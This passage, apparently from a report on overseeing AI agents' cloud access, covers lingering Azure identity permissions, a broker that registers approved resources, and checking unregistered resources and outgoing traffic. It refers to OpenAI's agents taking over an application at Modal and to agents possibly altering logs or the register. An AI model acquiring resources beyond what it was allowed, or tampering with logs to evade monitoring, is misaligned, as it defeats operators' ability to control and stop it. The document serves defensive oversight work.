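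Deleting a machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, may leave its permissions in place. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* explains that some identities exist independently of the machines that use them, so they keep their permissions after the machine is deleted. Anyone who can run code on a machine can also use every identity attached to it. If an identity gets its permissions through a group, removing it from the group may take several hours to have any effect, because Azure stores the old permissions for around 24 hours. This could delay an operator trying to stop an agent. Microsoft recommends granting permissions directly to the identity when changes must take effect quickly.

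These rules check what a user may attach to a machine, while Zhu and Wang's broker checks what the machine ended up with and what else the agent already holds, possibly at other providers. The clouds' own rules have the advantage that the provider applies them inside its own systems, where an agent can't avoid them by choosing a different tool. A company should probably tighten these rules first, then add a broker for resources that span several providers.

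### Resources missing from the register

The broker keeps a register of every resource it has approved, including the task each resource is for and what it can do. Staff can compare this register with the providers' lists of running machines and active accounts. Any resource in use but missing from the register must have bypassed the broker, and staff can isolate it without first working out the agent's motive. A missing entry is a problem even when staff can accurately explain what the agents are doing, as with OpenAI's port-sweep alert.

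The comparison works well only if honest purchases also go through the broker. Suppose 1% of a company's honest purchases bypass it. With one illicit acquisition among 10,000 a year, as in the earlier example, only about 1% of the unregistered resources will be illicit. If the company's cloud accounts reject requests that don't come from the broker, honest bypasses might fall from about 100 a year to one, and about half of the unregistered resources would then be illicit.

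Staff also need an independent list of the resources in use. The company's providers can't supply all of it, because they can't list resources that belong to somebody else, such as the application that OpenAI's agents took over at Modal. Staff could find some of these by checking outgoing traffic for destinations that match neither a registered resource nor an approved site. That check should have caught the package server's connections to Modal on 9 July, unless the agents could alter the traffic log or the register.
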